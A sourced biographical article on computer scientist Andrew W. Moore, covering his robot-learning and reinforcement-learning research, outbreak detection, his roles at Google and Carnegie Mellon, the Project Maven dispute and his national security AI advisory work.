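# Andrew W. Moore: from machine learning research at Carnegie Mellon to AI for national security

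## Education and machine learning research, from his papers and university records

Andrew W. Moore is a British-born American computer scientist. His field is machine learning, the kind of programming in which a system derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. He has worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, at Google and, more recently, as an adviser on defense. As a researcher he built robots that learn from stored experience, sped up learning by trial and error, and searched hospital records for early signs of an epidemic. He later sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress created in 2018, and founded the company Lovelace AI. His main posts were these:

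- 1991–1993: postdoctoral researcher, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- 1993–2006: faculty member in computer science and robotics, Carnegie Mellon University
- 2006–2014: founding director of Google's Pittsburgh engineering office
- August 2014 to the end of 2018: dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science
- January 2019 to January 2023: head of Google Cloud AI, which sells AI tools to companies and governments
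- From April 2023: adviser to US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military command responsible for the Middle East and Central Asia and parts of South Asia

The university dates come from two Carnegie Mellon press releases, *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science* (2014) and *Moore Steps Down as Dean of CMU's School of Computer Science* (2018). The January 2019 date for his return to Google comes from Google Cloud's profile *Andrew W. Moore*.

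### Education and the date of the doctorate

Moore earned his doctorate at the University of Cambridge under William Clocksin, listed as his adviser in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Andrew William Moore*. His first degree is less well documented. Wikipedia's draft article *Andrew Moore (Computer scientist)* lists it as mathematics and computer science, also at Cambridge, while Carnegie Mellon's releases mention only the doctorate.

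Sources give different years for Moore's doctorate. He submitted his dissertation, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control*, in October 1990, and Cambridge's Computer Laboratory issued it as a technical report that November. Carnegie Mellon dates the degree to 1991, which fits a submission late in the previous year, while the Genealogy Project gives 1990. CENTCOM's press release *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023) gives 2001, which is wrong and most likely a slip for 1991, since by 2001 Moore had been on the Carnegie Mellon faculty for eight years. Another Andrew W. Moore, Professor of Networked Systems at Cambridge, also has a Cambridge doctorate in computer science, which he took under Ian Leslie, according to the University of Cambridge's *General information* page about him.

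Moore went from Cambridge to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to work with Christopher Atkeson, who studied robot learning. A British and NATO fellowship paid for his post, and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported the work. Carnegie Mellon says he did two years of postdoctoral research before joining its faculty in 1993. According to SXSW's speaker profile *Andrew Moore*, he was a tenured professor for six years before he left for Google, which would mean he received tenure in about 2000.

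### Memory-based learning and kd-trees

The dissertation starts from a robot that has no model of itself or its surroundings and has to build one from sensor data. Moore used memory-based learning, which stores the robot's experiences themselves. Each entry in memory records the robot's state, the action it took and the behavior that followed. The program predicts the effect of a new action from the stored cases most like the present one. Many other learning methods compress experience into a set of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and adjust them slightly after each attempt.

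In *Fast, Robust Adaptive Control by Learning only Forward Models*, a paper from his MIT years, Moore argued that a robot that needs two thousand attempts to become competent will always be undesirable, whereas faster computers will make a controller that needs a lot of arithmetic practical. His controller uses its memory to predict the results of candidate actions until it finds one that should produce the required result. The robot then performs that action and stores what actually happened.

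Moore compared three ways to make a prediction from neighboring cases. Nearest neighbor copies the single closest case. Kernel regression averages the nearby cases, giving more weight to closer ones. Locally weighted regression fits a straight line through them with similar weighting. He tested each method on five control tasks, with 200 attempts at each, and counted the successes in the last hundred. No method did best on every task. On a task with sudden jumps, nearest neighbor succeeded 92 times and locally weighted regression 11 times. On a noisy linear task, nearest neighbor never succeeded and locally weighted regression succeeded 58 times. Tuning accounted for part of the difference. When the program chose how wide a neighborhood to use, locally weighted regression's score on the task with sudden jumps rose from 11 to 72.

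He also tried it on a real billiards robot, with one camera looking along the cue and another down at the table. The state was the position of the ball it had to pot, the action was the aim of the cue, and the behavior was the spot where the ball first met a cushion. Sinking the ball required an aim accurate to better than 1 percent. In fewer than 100 shots the robot reached a success rate of 70 percent, which Moore wrote was substantially better than he could achieve himself.

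A memory-based learner stores every case, so it keeps misleading readings that an incremental learner would gradually forget. To correct this, Moore removed each case in turn, predicted it from all the others, and dropped the cases that fitted badly. He used a similar check to set how quickly old cases should lose weight when the environment drifted.

Speed was still a problem. After 100 shots, the billiards robot's workstation needed 0.8 seconds to choose an aim, because it compared each query with the stored cases, and the list kept growing. Moore's dissertation had a solution, the kd-tree, which is an index for points in a space of k dimensions. J. Bentley and others had analyzed kd-trees in the 1970s, and Moore adapted them to robot learning. Each node holds one stored case and cuts the space in two along one dimension, with the cases below the cut on one branch and those above it on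 the other, and further cuts divide each half again.

To find the case nearest to a new situation, the program goes down the tree to the region containing the situation and takes the case there as a provisional answer. Any closer case must lie inside a circle (in more dimensions, a sphere) centered on the new situation and passing through the provisional answer. The program then goes back up the tree, checking at each fork whether the circle overlaps the region on the other side of the cut. If so, it searches that side too, shrinking the circle whenever it finds a closer case. Otherwise, it skips that side without measuring the distance to any case there.

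In *An introductory tutorial on kd-trees*, a chapter of his dissertation, Moore (1991) measured how much computation the trees saved on random data. With 10,000 cases spread over ten dimensions, a search computed 248 distances on average. Beyond a certain size, adding cases to the tree had no detectable effect on the computation needed, but the computation rose steeply with the number of independent ways in which the data varied. The saving nearly vanished when the queries did not resemble the stored cases. In one test, Moore placed the cases on a three-dimensional surface and let the queries fall anywhere in ten-dimensional space, and the average search checked 8,396 of the 10,000 cases. He concluded that real-time search was practical for robots whose data had fewer than about ten underlying dimensions.

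### Prioritized sweeping

In the billiards task, the robot received the result of each shot immediately. In reinforcement learning, a learner uses trial and error to work out which actions earn rewards, but those rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them. The usual approach is to estimate a value for every state, which is the total reward the learner can expect from that state onward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1.

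Incremental methods such as Q-learning adjust one estimate after each step. They need little computing and a great deal of experience. Classical methods build a model of the whole system from the data and solve it again after every step, which uses the data well but runs slowly. Moore and Atkeson (1993), in *Prioritized Sweeping*, kept the model and rationed the computing. After each step the algorithm proceeds as follows:

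1. It updates the model: how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and with what reward.
2. It recalculates the value of the state that the learner has just left.
3. It measures how much that value changed. Every predecessor, meaning a state from which some action can lead to this one, goes into a queue. Its priority is the size of the change multiplied by the estimated probability of that transition, unless it already has a higher one.
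4. It takes the state with the highest priority, recalculates its value, queues its predecessors in turn, and continues until the queue is empty or the allotted number of updates runs out.

In the notation that Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Moore used in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, the value update is:

V(s) := maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the estimated reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the estimated probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is therefore what the best available action yields in immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

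Suppose states A, B and C lead in a line to a goal, the step from C to the goal earns a reward of 10, no other step earns a reward, and γ is 0.9. All values start at zero. When the learner first reaches the goal, C's value becomes 10. B always leads to C, so B enters the queue with priority 10, and its value becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. That change puts A in the queue, and A's value becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. All three values are correct after one trip and three updates.

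A one-step learner updates each state only on leaving it. On the first trip, only C changes, because the values ahead of A and B are still zero when the learner leaves them. B reaches 9 on the second trip and A reaches 8.1 on the third. This assumes that the learner adopts each new estimate in full; if it moves only part of the way, it needs more trips. In a corridor of a hundred states, the learner would need at least a hundred trips.

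Moore and Atkeson tested the method on mazes in *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, the shorter conference paper that preceded the journal article. The closest competing method was Richard Sutton's Dyna, which also learns a model and makes extra updates after each step, but picks the states to update at random. In the comparison below, both programs explored by treating unknown parts of the maze as promising, and could process ten states per step. The figures are the steps of experience each program needed before 98 percent of its later decisions were optimal.

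| Maze size | Optimistic Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| 15 states | 300 | 150 |
| 117 states | 900 | 1,200 |
| 605 states | 21,000 | 6,000 |
| 4,528 states | 245,000 | 59,000 |

Prioritized sweeping did worse on the 117-state maze and clearly better on the large ones. Its advantage shrank when Moore and Atkeson corrupted half of the moves at random in a 4,528-state maze, where Dyna took 310,000 steps and prioritized sweeping took 200,000. They also tested the programs on steering a rod through a cluttered space with up to 15,000 states. Prioritized sweeping found the shortest path after 14,000 steps and 330 seconds, and optimistic Dyna found it after 55,000 steps and 1,500 seconds. Q-learning had covered less than a quarter of the route after 200,000 steps.

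The 1996 survey compares the experience and computing that three learning methods needed in a maze of 3,277 states. Q-learning took 531,000 steps, Dyna 62,000 and prioritized sweeping 28,000. Q-learning makes one update per step, so it made 531,000 updates, while prioritized sweeping made 1,010,000 and Dyna 3,055,000. Prioritized sweeping therefore used about twice as much computing as Q-learning but needed only a nineteenth of the experience. That trade-off is worthwhile for a robot, but not for a program that can easily simulate millions of steps.

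Peng and Williams independently developed nearly the same algorithm, as Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge. Later research kept the principle that a learner should focus its computation where its estimates could change most. In 2016 Tom Schaul and colleagues applied it to neural networks that learn from a store of past experiences. Their system replays surprising experiences more often than expected ones, and it does not need the table of states or the list of predecessors, which become unmanageable in large problems.

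### The 1996 survey

Kaelbling and Littman were at Brown University when they wrote the survey with Moore. It presents reinforcement learning as a class of problems rather than a set of techniques. It discusses the choices a designer faces: how to balance trying new actions against using known good ones, whether to learn a model, how to generalize from one state to similar ones, and what to do when the learner cannot observe the full state.

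The three authors concluded that many techniques worked on small problems but very few scaled to large ones. In every real application they examined, the designers had added knowledge of their own, for instance by splitting a robot's task into parts. The authors recommended adding such knowledge openly and giving up on systems that start with none.

One of their examples is a food-factory machine that fills containers with products of varying weight and must keep the average weight at or above the declared figure. The survey credits the work to an unnamed co-author. This was probably Moore, since the system combined prioritized sweeping with locally weighted regression, and he later listed production-line control for the confectioner Mars among his group's projects. The program divided the task into 200,000 states and made one decision every few minutes, which left time to recompute all the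 values between decisions. In simulation it typically cut waste by a factor of ten. Kaelbling and colleagues report that several US factories had put the system into use, but they give no figures for its performance there.

### The Auton Lab and the detection of outbreaks

At Carnegie Mellon, Moore ran the Auton Lab, a research group whose focus gradually shifted from robots to large data sets. Speed remained a concern in the later work. *Andrew W. Moore, PhD*, his page on the user-edited academic family tree Neurotree, lists a 1998 paper with M. S. Lee on storing summary statistics in advance for large data sets, and a 2007 paper that uses kd-trees to link sightings of the same asteroid on different nights.

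A 2004 lecture by Moore, Wong and colleagues, *Rule-Based Anomaly Pattern Detection for Detecting Disease Outbreaks*, shows that the group had come to work for a wide range of clients. The group's sponsors included the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the machinery maker Caterpillar. The slides name five leading applications: astrophysics, drug screening, self-adjusting engines, biomedical security and intelligence data. In the intelligence work, a program searched noisy records of where people had traveled or stayed to find groups whose shared movements could not be explained by coincidence. Carnegie Mellon, Moore's employer, said in a press release that dozens of commercial, university and government applications used the lab's algorithms by 2014, but it did not list them.

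The biomedical work is the best documented. Weng-Keen Wong, one of Moore's doctoral students, developed it with Moore and with Gregory Cooper and Michael Wagner of the University of Pittsburgh. Laboratory confirmation of a disease can take days or weeks, so the four worked from the symptoms of patients arriving at emergency departments. The standard technique was to watch one daily count, such as respiratory cases, and raise an alarm when it peaked. That works if officials know which disease to expect, but a small outbreak in one neighborhood or age group can go unnoticed in the total.

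*What's Strange About Recent Events (WSARE)*, by Wong, Moore and colleagues (2005), describes a program that checks groups of patients. It takes the day's records, with names removed, and tests groups defined by a single attribute, such as patients in their thirties or from the northwest. For each group, it compares the share of that day's cases with the share in a baseline period and calculates how likely such a difference would be by chance. It then tries adding a second attribute to the group whose difference is least likely to be due to chance, and keeps the pair only if each attribute makes a significant difference.

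A search through many groups will always find something odd. To correct for this, the program shuffles the dates among the records 1,000 times, repeats the search each time, and counts how often the shuffled data yield a pattern at least as striking. In an example from Moore and colleagues, 48 of 134 patients on one December day were in their thirties, compared with 45 of 265 on the comparison days. Taken alone, the difference had a probability of 0.00005, but after the correction the figure was 0.03.

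The choice of baseline matters as much. An early version of the program compared each day with the same weekday five to eight weeks before, which fails when the flu season begins in between. Version 3.0 learns a Bayesian network, a model of how the attributes influence one another's probabilities, from all past records. It then uses the network to generate a baseline of 10,000 artificial records for a day with today's season, weekday, weather and level of flu.

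Wong and colleagues tested the program on 100 simulated data sets, each covering two years in a city with an anthrax release on a random date. At a rate of one false alarm a month, version 3.0 detected the release within one to two days. One day was the minimum possible, because the simulation delayed all data by a day. Methods that monitored a single count did clearly worse. A simpler version, which used only past days with exactly matching conditions, also detected the release within one to two days, so the Bayesian network accounts for only part of the gain.

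The four researchers stated most of the test's limits themselves. They had built the simulator by hand to produce noisy data and did not intend it as a realistic model of an epidemic. They also left out releases too small to cause more than eight reported cases on any day. There was no agreed list of past outbreaks for real hospital records, so they could show the program's alarms but not count its hits and misses. One alarm in Moore's slides came from Utah on a Saturday in June. Of 907 recent records, 19 were hemorrhagic cases from before two in the afternoon, compared with a usual 50 of 6,205. Chance alone would produce a result that significant about once in twenty runs.

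## Leading engineers and a university school, from employers' records and the press

### Google Pittsburgh, 2006–2014

In 2005 Google was losing recruits because of California house prices. Peter Norvig, its director of research, said that people with a house and family often turned down an offer at headquarters once they saw what their money would buy there. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon were seeking ties with the company at the time. Manuel Blum and his student Luis von Ahn had shown Google's founders a game in which players label pictures for image search. Lenore Blum had proposed a small joint laboratory on campus, and Larry Page, one of the founders, told her to think bigger.

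Randal Bryant, then dean of computer science, learned that Google was also trying to hire Moore, and the two sides began to work together. Moore wanted to stay in Pittsburgh. Google spokeswoman Sonya Boralv called him the driving factor in the company's choice of the city, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *A look back* (2015), which reprints an article from about 2006. The university had announced his appointment in December 2005 in *Carnegie Mellon Professor Chosen To Head Google Engineering Office in Pittsburgh*. The plan then was for the office to build search tools.

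Moore and Kamal Nigam were the office's first two employees, TribLIVE reported four years later, when about half the staff were Carnegie Mellon graduates. By December 2010 the office had more than 150 engineers, Moore (2010) wrote in *It's a beautiful day in this neighborhood* on Google's blog. Pittsburgh Magazine's *G-Whiz* gives the same number and adds that Google took another 70,000 square feet a month later, enough for up to 350 more people. When Moore left in 2014, Carnegie Mellon University put the staff in the hundreds. The headcounts all come from Google or Moore, but local reporters saw the new building and covered its expansion.

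The main teams worked on Product Search and ad quality. Moore told Pittsburgh Magazine that ad targeting was one of the world's biggest software challenges. A search engine that charges by the click earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, so it has to estimate how likely a user is to click on each ad. The expected income from showing an ad once is the advertiser's bid multiplied by that probability.

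A common way to estimate the probability is logistic regression. Each past showing of an ad becomes a training example, labeled with whether the person clicked. Its features might include the words of the search, the text of the ad, its position on the page and the type of device. The program learns a weight for every feature, adds up the weights of those present to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability:

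p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one ad scores −4, which gives a click probability of 1.8 percent, and its advertiser bids $2. Each showing is worth 3.6 cents on average. A second ad suits the search better and scores −3, which gives 4.7 percent. Its advertiser bids $1, but each showing is worth 4.7 cents on average, so the second ad should win the place.

When someone clicks on an ad, the program raises the weights of the features present, and when nobody does, it lowers them slightly. Clicks are rare, so it needs a huge number of examples. People also click more on ads at the top of the page, and the program has to separate that effect from the appeal of the ad itself. A new ad has no click history. Moore's billiards robot stored every case it encountered, but an advertising system handles far more cases.

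Moore later ran engineering for Google Shopping, with a team spread over California, Pittsburgh, Toronto and Zurich. His SXSW biography describes a growing repository of knowledge about everything in the retail world. That sounds like a knowledge graph, a database that links people, things and events so that a program can combine facts from separate sources. Carnegie Mellon credited him with "essential engineering contributions" to AdWords, Shopping and Search. Press reports confirm what the office worked on, but they do not show how much Moore himself contributed to the results.

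### Dean of the School of Computer Science, 2014–2018

Moore succeeded Bryant as dean in August 2014. U.S. News & World Report had ranked the school's graduate program in computer science first since 2011. Over Moore's first four years, the entering undergraduate class grew from 139 students to 211, and women reached parity with men in three successive classes. The school created undergraduate degrees in computational biology and artificial intelligence. Moore also set up CMU AI, an initiative that brought together more than 200 faculty members from across the campus, and started outreach to schools to draw more minority students into computer science.

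These figures come from Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of his departure. Aupperlee (2018) gave the same enrollment numbers in *Andrew Moore to step down as dean*, in the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review, though newspapers normally get such numbers from the university. He also reported that women made up more than half of the 2017 class, a first for the school, and that the AI degree was the first for undergraduates in the United States.

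It is hard to say how much of this was Moore's doing, because a dean can argue for a larger class and back a new degree, but professors design the courses and students have to apply. Carnegie Mellon wrote that Moore had "pushed" for growth in response to overwhelming demand for the school's graduates, but any dean in those years would have faced that demand. The effort to recruit women began before his term. By 2005 the university was crediting Women@SCS, a Google-sponsored group within the school, with helping to attract and keep female students. A comparison with similar schools over the same four years would help settle the question, but neither the university nor Aupperlee made one. The case for crediting Moore is strongest for CMU AI, which the university says he established.

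Universities worried at the time that companies were hiring away the people who trained the next generation of AI researchers. Moore left Carnegie Mellon for Google twice. CIO Dive raised this criticism when it reported his second move, but noted that the move was closer to an exchange because his predecessor at Google was returning to Stanford.

### Project Maven and the dispute over his hiring

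Moore succeeded Fei-Fei Li, who had led Google Cloud AI for almost two years. Diane Greene, then chief executive of Google Cloud, announced the change on September 10, 2018, in *Google Cloud AI* (Greene, 2018). She wrote that Li was returning to her professorship as planned and that Moore would advise the company until he joined full-time at the end of the year. He would work from Pittsburgh. The business he was to run had just been through a staff revolt and had more than 15,000 paying customers.

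The cause was Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that began in 2017 and uses AI to detect objects of interest in drone and other imagery. In July 2017, Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor said that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Google's involvement became public in March 2018. The military was using TensorFlow, Google's free machine learning software, and a company spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that the military would use it only on unclassified data.

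Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100 signatures in early April and noted that software for interpreting video could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. The total later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). In May, Fortune (2018) relayed a report that about a dozen employees were resigning.

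Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, replied that the same analysis might save 500 Americans or 500 innocent civilians from an attack. He argued that the protesters were creating a moral hazard for themselves by refusing to help. Both sides assumed that the software could affect who lived and who died, but they disagreed about whether that was a reason for Google to take part or to stay away.

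Google gave way on June 1, 2018, saying that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published the company's AI principles. Google set itself seven objectives: its AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards and go only to uses that fit these aims. It also listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

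- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The company would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The weapons pledge did not clearly rule out another contract like Maven, because it depended on a technology's principal purpose or implementation, and software that finds vehicles in drone footage can serve many purposes.

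Greene announced Moore's appointment three months later. Business Insider pointed out that the announcement had left out his role as co-chair of an AI task force at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense policy. The other co-chair was Work, whom the press had called the driving force behind Maven. A former employee who had objected to Maven said the hiring was like "a punch in the face" to the more than 4,000 people who had signed the letter. Google declined to comment. The Next Web (2018) also reported Moore's link to Work that week. The criticism came from one unnamed person who had already left, and Business Insider mentioned no petition or resignation over Moore himself.

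Some reports also linked Li's departure to Maven. In leaked emails she had warned colleagues that the press would seize on any suggestion that Google was secretly building weapons. Google said it had planned the succession, and Silicon Republic found no indication that the protest had caused her to leave.

Moore had been open about his defense work. His university biography mentioned the detection and surveillance of terror threats, and he had contributed to a 2017 Navy advisory report on unmanned systems. When CNAS announced the task force, he said his condition was that AI should empower people and leave the final decision to a human. Maven could have met that condition, since the software picked out objects for a human analyst to judge. But the letter's signers had asked that Google keep out of such work altogether.

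The Maven contract still had about two months to run when Moore took up his post in January 2019. That spring Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that an internal ethics review had approved the project's new technology vendor, The Intercept (2019) reported. Google kept its ties to the military under Moore. In August he addressed an Air Force technology conference in Alabama, according to DVIDS (2019), the US military's media service. In November Walker told a conference of the NSCAI, the commission on which Moore sat, that Google was "eager to do more" for the Defense Department and was seeking certification to handle classified data. According to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019), the current projects included cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, and Walker did not go as far as saying that Google would return to Maven.

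Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025, two years after Moore left. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that a spokesperson asked about the change referred only to the post. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google had replaced its list of excluded uses with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence.

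In 2026 Google and seven other companies agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned that October over Google's military contracts.

### Google Cloud AI, 2019–2023

Moore made his best-known remark about AI before he formally took charge, telling customers at a Google Cloud event on November 14, 2018, that "AI is currently very, very stupid." According to CNET's report, *'AI is very, very stupid,' says Google's AI leader*, Moore said that AI was very good at certain things the human brain cannot handle, but that nobody could get it to reason generally, such as by drawing analogies or thinking creatively. He also thought that existing tools could do a great deal for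 safety and productivity. He was describing the systems of 2018, most of which did one narrow task each, and the remark no longer fits the leading models.

This view of the tools of the day as useful but narrow fit his plans for the business, which were to get them to people who had problems to solve. In July 2019 he told a VentureBeat conference that he was "quite frightened" by the number of potential problems in the world and wanted as many people as possible to have the technology to deal with them (VentureBeat, 2019). He also stressed the need to connect algorithm developers with people from other disciplines. Quartz's *Google's AI is growing up* took similar comments as a sign that business results now mattered more than experiments at Google Cloud.

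One example was a program that inspects factory products for defects. Moore's engineers tried to teach it the general concept of a defect, so that a new customer would not have to supply a million pictures of good and bad products. Moore told a Fortune conference that about ten of each would now be enough. Fortune (2022) reported that Microsoft and at least half a dozen other suppliers offered systems similar to Google's.

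Defense One (2023), working from a press release, listed the products he was responsible for. They included Vertex AI, a platform where customers train and run their own models; Contact Center AI, which handles conversations with callers and helps the staff who take calls; Anti Money Laundering AI; and tools for computer vision and logistics.

Published results are most detailed for the money-laundering product. Banks have traditionally looked for laundering with software that raises an alert whenever a transaction matches a fixed rule written by a person. A rule might flag every cash deposit above $10,000. A criminal who knows or guesses the limit can make several deposits of $9,500, while an honest customer who sells a car and deposits over $10,000 in cash triggers an alert. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces AI-powered money laundering detection service* (2023) explained that banks have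 to rewrite the rules by hand when launderers change tactics.

Google's product uses a machine learning model to give each of a bank's customers a risk score. The model calculates the score from the bank's own data on transaction patterns, links between customers, and customers' identities. It can therefore detect combinations of signs that no single rule covers, such as a sudden change in someone's habits followed by money moving quickly through several accounts. Investigators see both the score and the reasons for it.

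The results were published only after Moore had left. Google Cloud (2023) launched the product publicly in June 2023 and said that the bank HSBC was detecting two to four times as much true risk with over 60 percent fewer alerts. In November, Richard May (2023), a head of financial crime at HSBC, reported in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* that detection had risen about twofold in commercial banking and almost fourfold in retail banking. He explained that the bank had compared the twelve months after the switch with the twelve months before, adjusting for the season and leaving out the first month. HSBC must therefore have started using the product by late 2022, while Moore was still in charge.

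Google Cloud cites an industry estimate that about 98 percent of rule-based alerts never lead to a suspicious activity report, the form a bank uses to report its suspicions to the authorities. At that rate, 1,000 alerts produce 20 reports. If HSBC started from there, its figures would mean roughly 400 alerts and 40 to 80 reports. Between one in ten and one in five alerts would then lead to a report, up from one in fifty.

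That would be a large improvement, but the evidence has weaknesses. HSBC compared two periods rather than running both systems at the same time on the same customers, so other changes at the bank could have contributed. Google Cloud measured detection by the number of reports filed, which record suspicions rather than proven crimes. Both accounts appeared on Google's sites, and HSBC and Google both had reason to present the project as a success.

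Moore left Google in January 2023. He told Defense One that he wanted to find projects and missions where he could have a big impact, and that the search had led him to the Defense Department and CENTCOM.

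## National security advice, from official documents and testimony

### The 2017 talk and the CNAS task force

Moore was speaking to defense audiences about AI before he agreed to return to Google. On November 1, 2017, while he was dean, he gave the opening keynote at CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit*. This is most likely the talk on global security that Business Insider quoted a year later. In the quoted talk, Moore said that "we" could afford to watch almost the whole world with autonomous drones. He added that he was not saying anyone would want to, but he saw no technical obstacle and said, "This is now practical." Business Insider quoted no estimate of the cost or the number of drones, so the claim is hard to test.

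In the same talk he said it was an open question whether engineers could build personal assistants for commanders, like those in consumer devices, that would clear up the confusion of battle without overloading them with information. He also described AI as a threat, because if a gifted graduate student could build something quickly, someone with worse intentions could too.

CNAS, the Washington think tank, launched its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security on March 15, 2018, with Moore and Robert Work as co-chairs. In his June preface to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers, Work wrote that the members would discuss how to keep the US lead in AI research, help the federal government use AI, make its use in national security safe and responsible, and counter malicious uses. Moore missed the press briefing on launch day. According to CNAS's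 *Transcript* (2018), Work told reporters that he expected to spend 18 months on these questions and that the country should have a national AI agency.

In the launch announcement from CNAS (2018), Moore set the condition that AI should work in a way that "keeps ultimate decision authority with the human". He did not say how close to the final act the human decision had to come. On a loose reading, a commander could meet this condition by approving the launch of a weapon that then finds its own target.

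The project's most detailed plan was CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019), by Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen. They wanted federal spending on AI research to reach $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025, roughly a fivefold increase. By their figures, unclassified defense spending on AI research was about $4 billion in fiscal 2020, and the White House had requested nearly $1 billion for civilian work. They also proposed more visas for skilled workers and joint export controls with allies on chip-making machines. Paul Scharre, the task force's executive director, called this the project's sixth report on AI and thanked the task force for contributing, according to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020). Moore's task force helped produce the recommendations, but he was not one of the report's authors, so they are not evidence of his personal views.

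Moore had left the task force by August 19, 2021, when CNAS (2021) announced that Sarah Sewall of the investment firm IQT was joining Work as co-chair. Sewall had earlier joined as an ordinary member, as MeriTalk's *CNAS AI Task Force Announces New Member* reported. The membership list no longer included Moore, though it did include another Google employee, Charina Chou. CNAS gave neither a date nor a reason for his departure. The task force closed in 2023.

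### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the NSCAI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. The chair of a U.S. House hearing later described its task as considering how the United States could advance AI, machine learning and related technologies to meet its security and defense needs. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Work was vice chair. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists Moore among the fifteen commissioners, along with Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

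Those four worked for companies that sold cloud computing, the rental of computing power and software over the internet. Critics objected that they were advising the government on a technology that their employers hoped to sell to it. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose the same four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. This does not show that the commission influenced the award, since the companies were the leading American suppliers and the Pentagon ran its own competition. There was also a case for appointing the four, because few people outside such companies had run AI systems on a large scale. But they also had a financial interest, so it was important for outsiders to see how the commission reached its advice.

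The commission at first met in private. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, sued for the commission's records. The commission argued that it was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December 2019. In June 2020 he ruled that the commission also had to follow the law on federal advisory committees, which requires open meetings and published papers. He rejected the government's argument that one body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee, holding that Congress could impose both sets of duties. The commission began holding public meetings that summer, about eight months before it finished its report.

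The lawsuit also made some of Moore's emails public. Those published by EPIC (2020) begin in April 2019 and suggest that he chaired Working Group 1, on AI research. Before its first meeting on May 8, he asked the staff how many people were starting degrees, doctorates and faculty careers in computer science, statistics and AI, broken down by gender and by whether they came from abroad. The Computing Research Association supplied 14 years of survey data on computer science and AI, which Moore called "excellent data," but had nothing comparable on statistics.

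The agenda for that meeting covered research trends in the United States, China and Europe, a 20-year research plan drawn up by academics, and an analysis of Pentagon AI spending by the data company Govini. Afterward the staff asked Govini how it had defined AI, since a broader definition would count more of the same budget as AI spending. They also followed up on Moore's question about combined spending on AI and big data. On May 20, a five-hour flight delay kept Moore from the full commission's meeting, so he arranged to brief it by phone. Staff drafted his talking points and a slide.

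He was also slow to complete his security clearance forms. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, hoped to get him an interim clearance for the May 20 briefings, but on May 4 Moore was still asking how much he had to disclose about foreign business contacts. As chairman, Moore asked for numbers and relied on his staff for much of the preparation, according to the emails. The emails contain less about his opinions because the government blacked out the four tasks the group took from its first meetings.

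The commission published its final report in March 2021. Its main targets were these:

- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025.
- Federal spending on civilian AI research should double each year and reach $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026.
- The Pentagon's science agency, DARPA, should receive another $20 million for research on AI-enabled cyber defense.

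The $32 billion target was well above the $25 billion that CNAS had proposed for defense and civilian research together. The commissioners presented AI as a contest between nations, urging the government in the summary of NSCAI's *Chapter 9* to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it."

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It judged that the United States could use them lawfully if they were properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorized their use. Opponents of these weapons answer that a commander's approval means little if the weapon chooses its own target hours later, in circumstances the commander did not foresee. The commission also asked the United States to affirm publicly that only humans could authorize a nuclear launch, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

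The commission's condition is consistent with the looser reading of Moore's 2018 principle, but the report was a collective document and does not show that he would have set the same condition himself. He did support the commission's work in general. In 2022 he told senators that it had made "strong recommendations" and thanked them for backing it.

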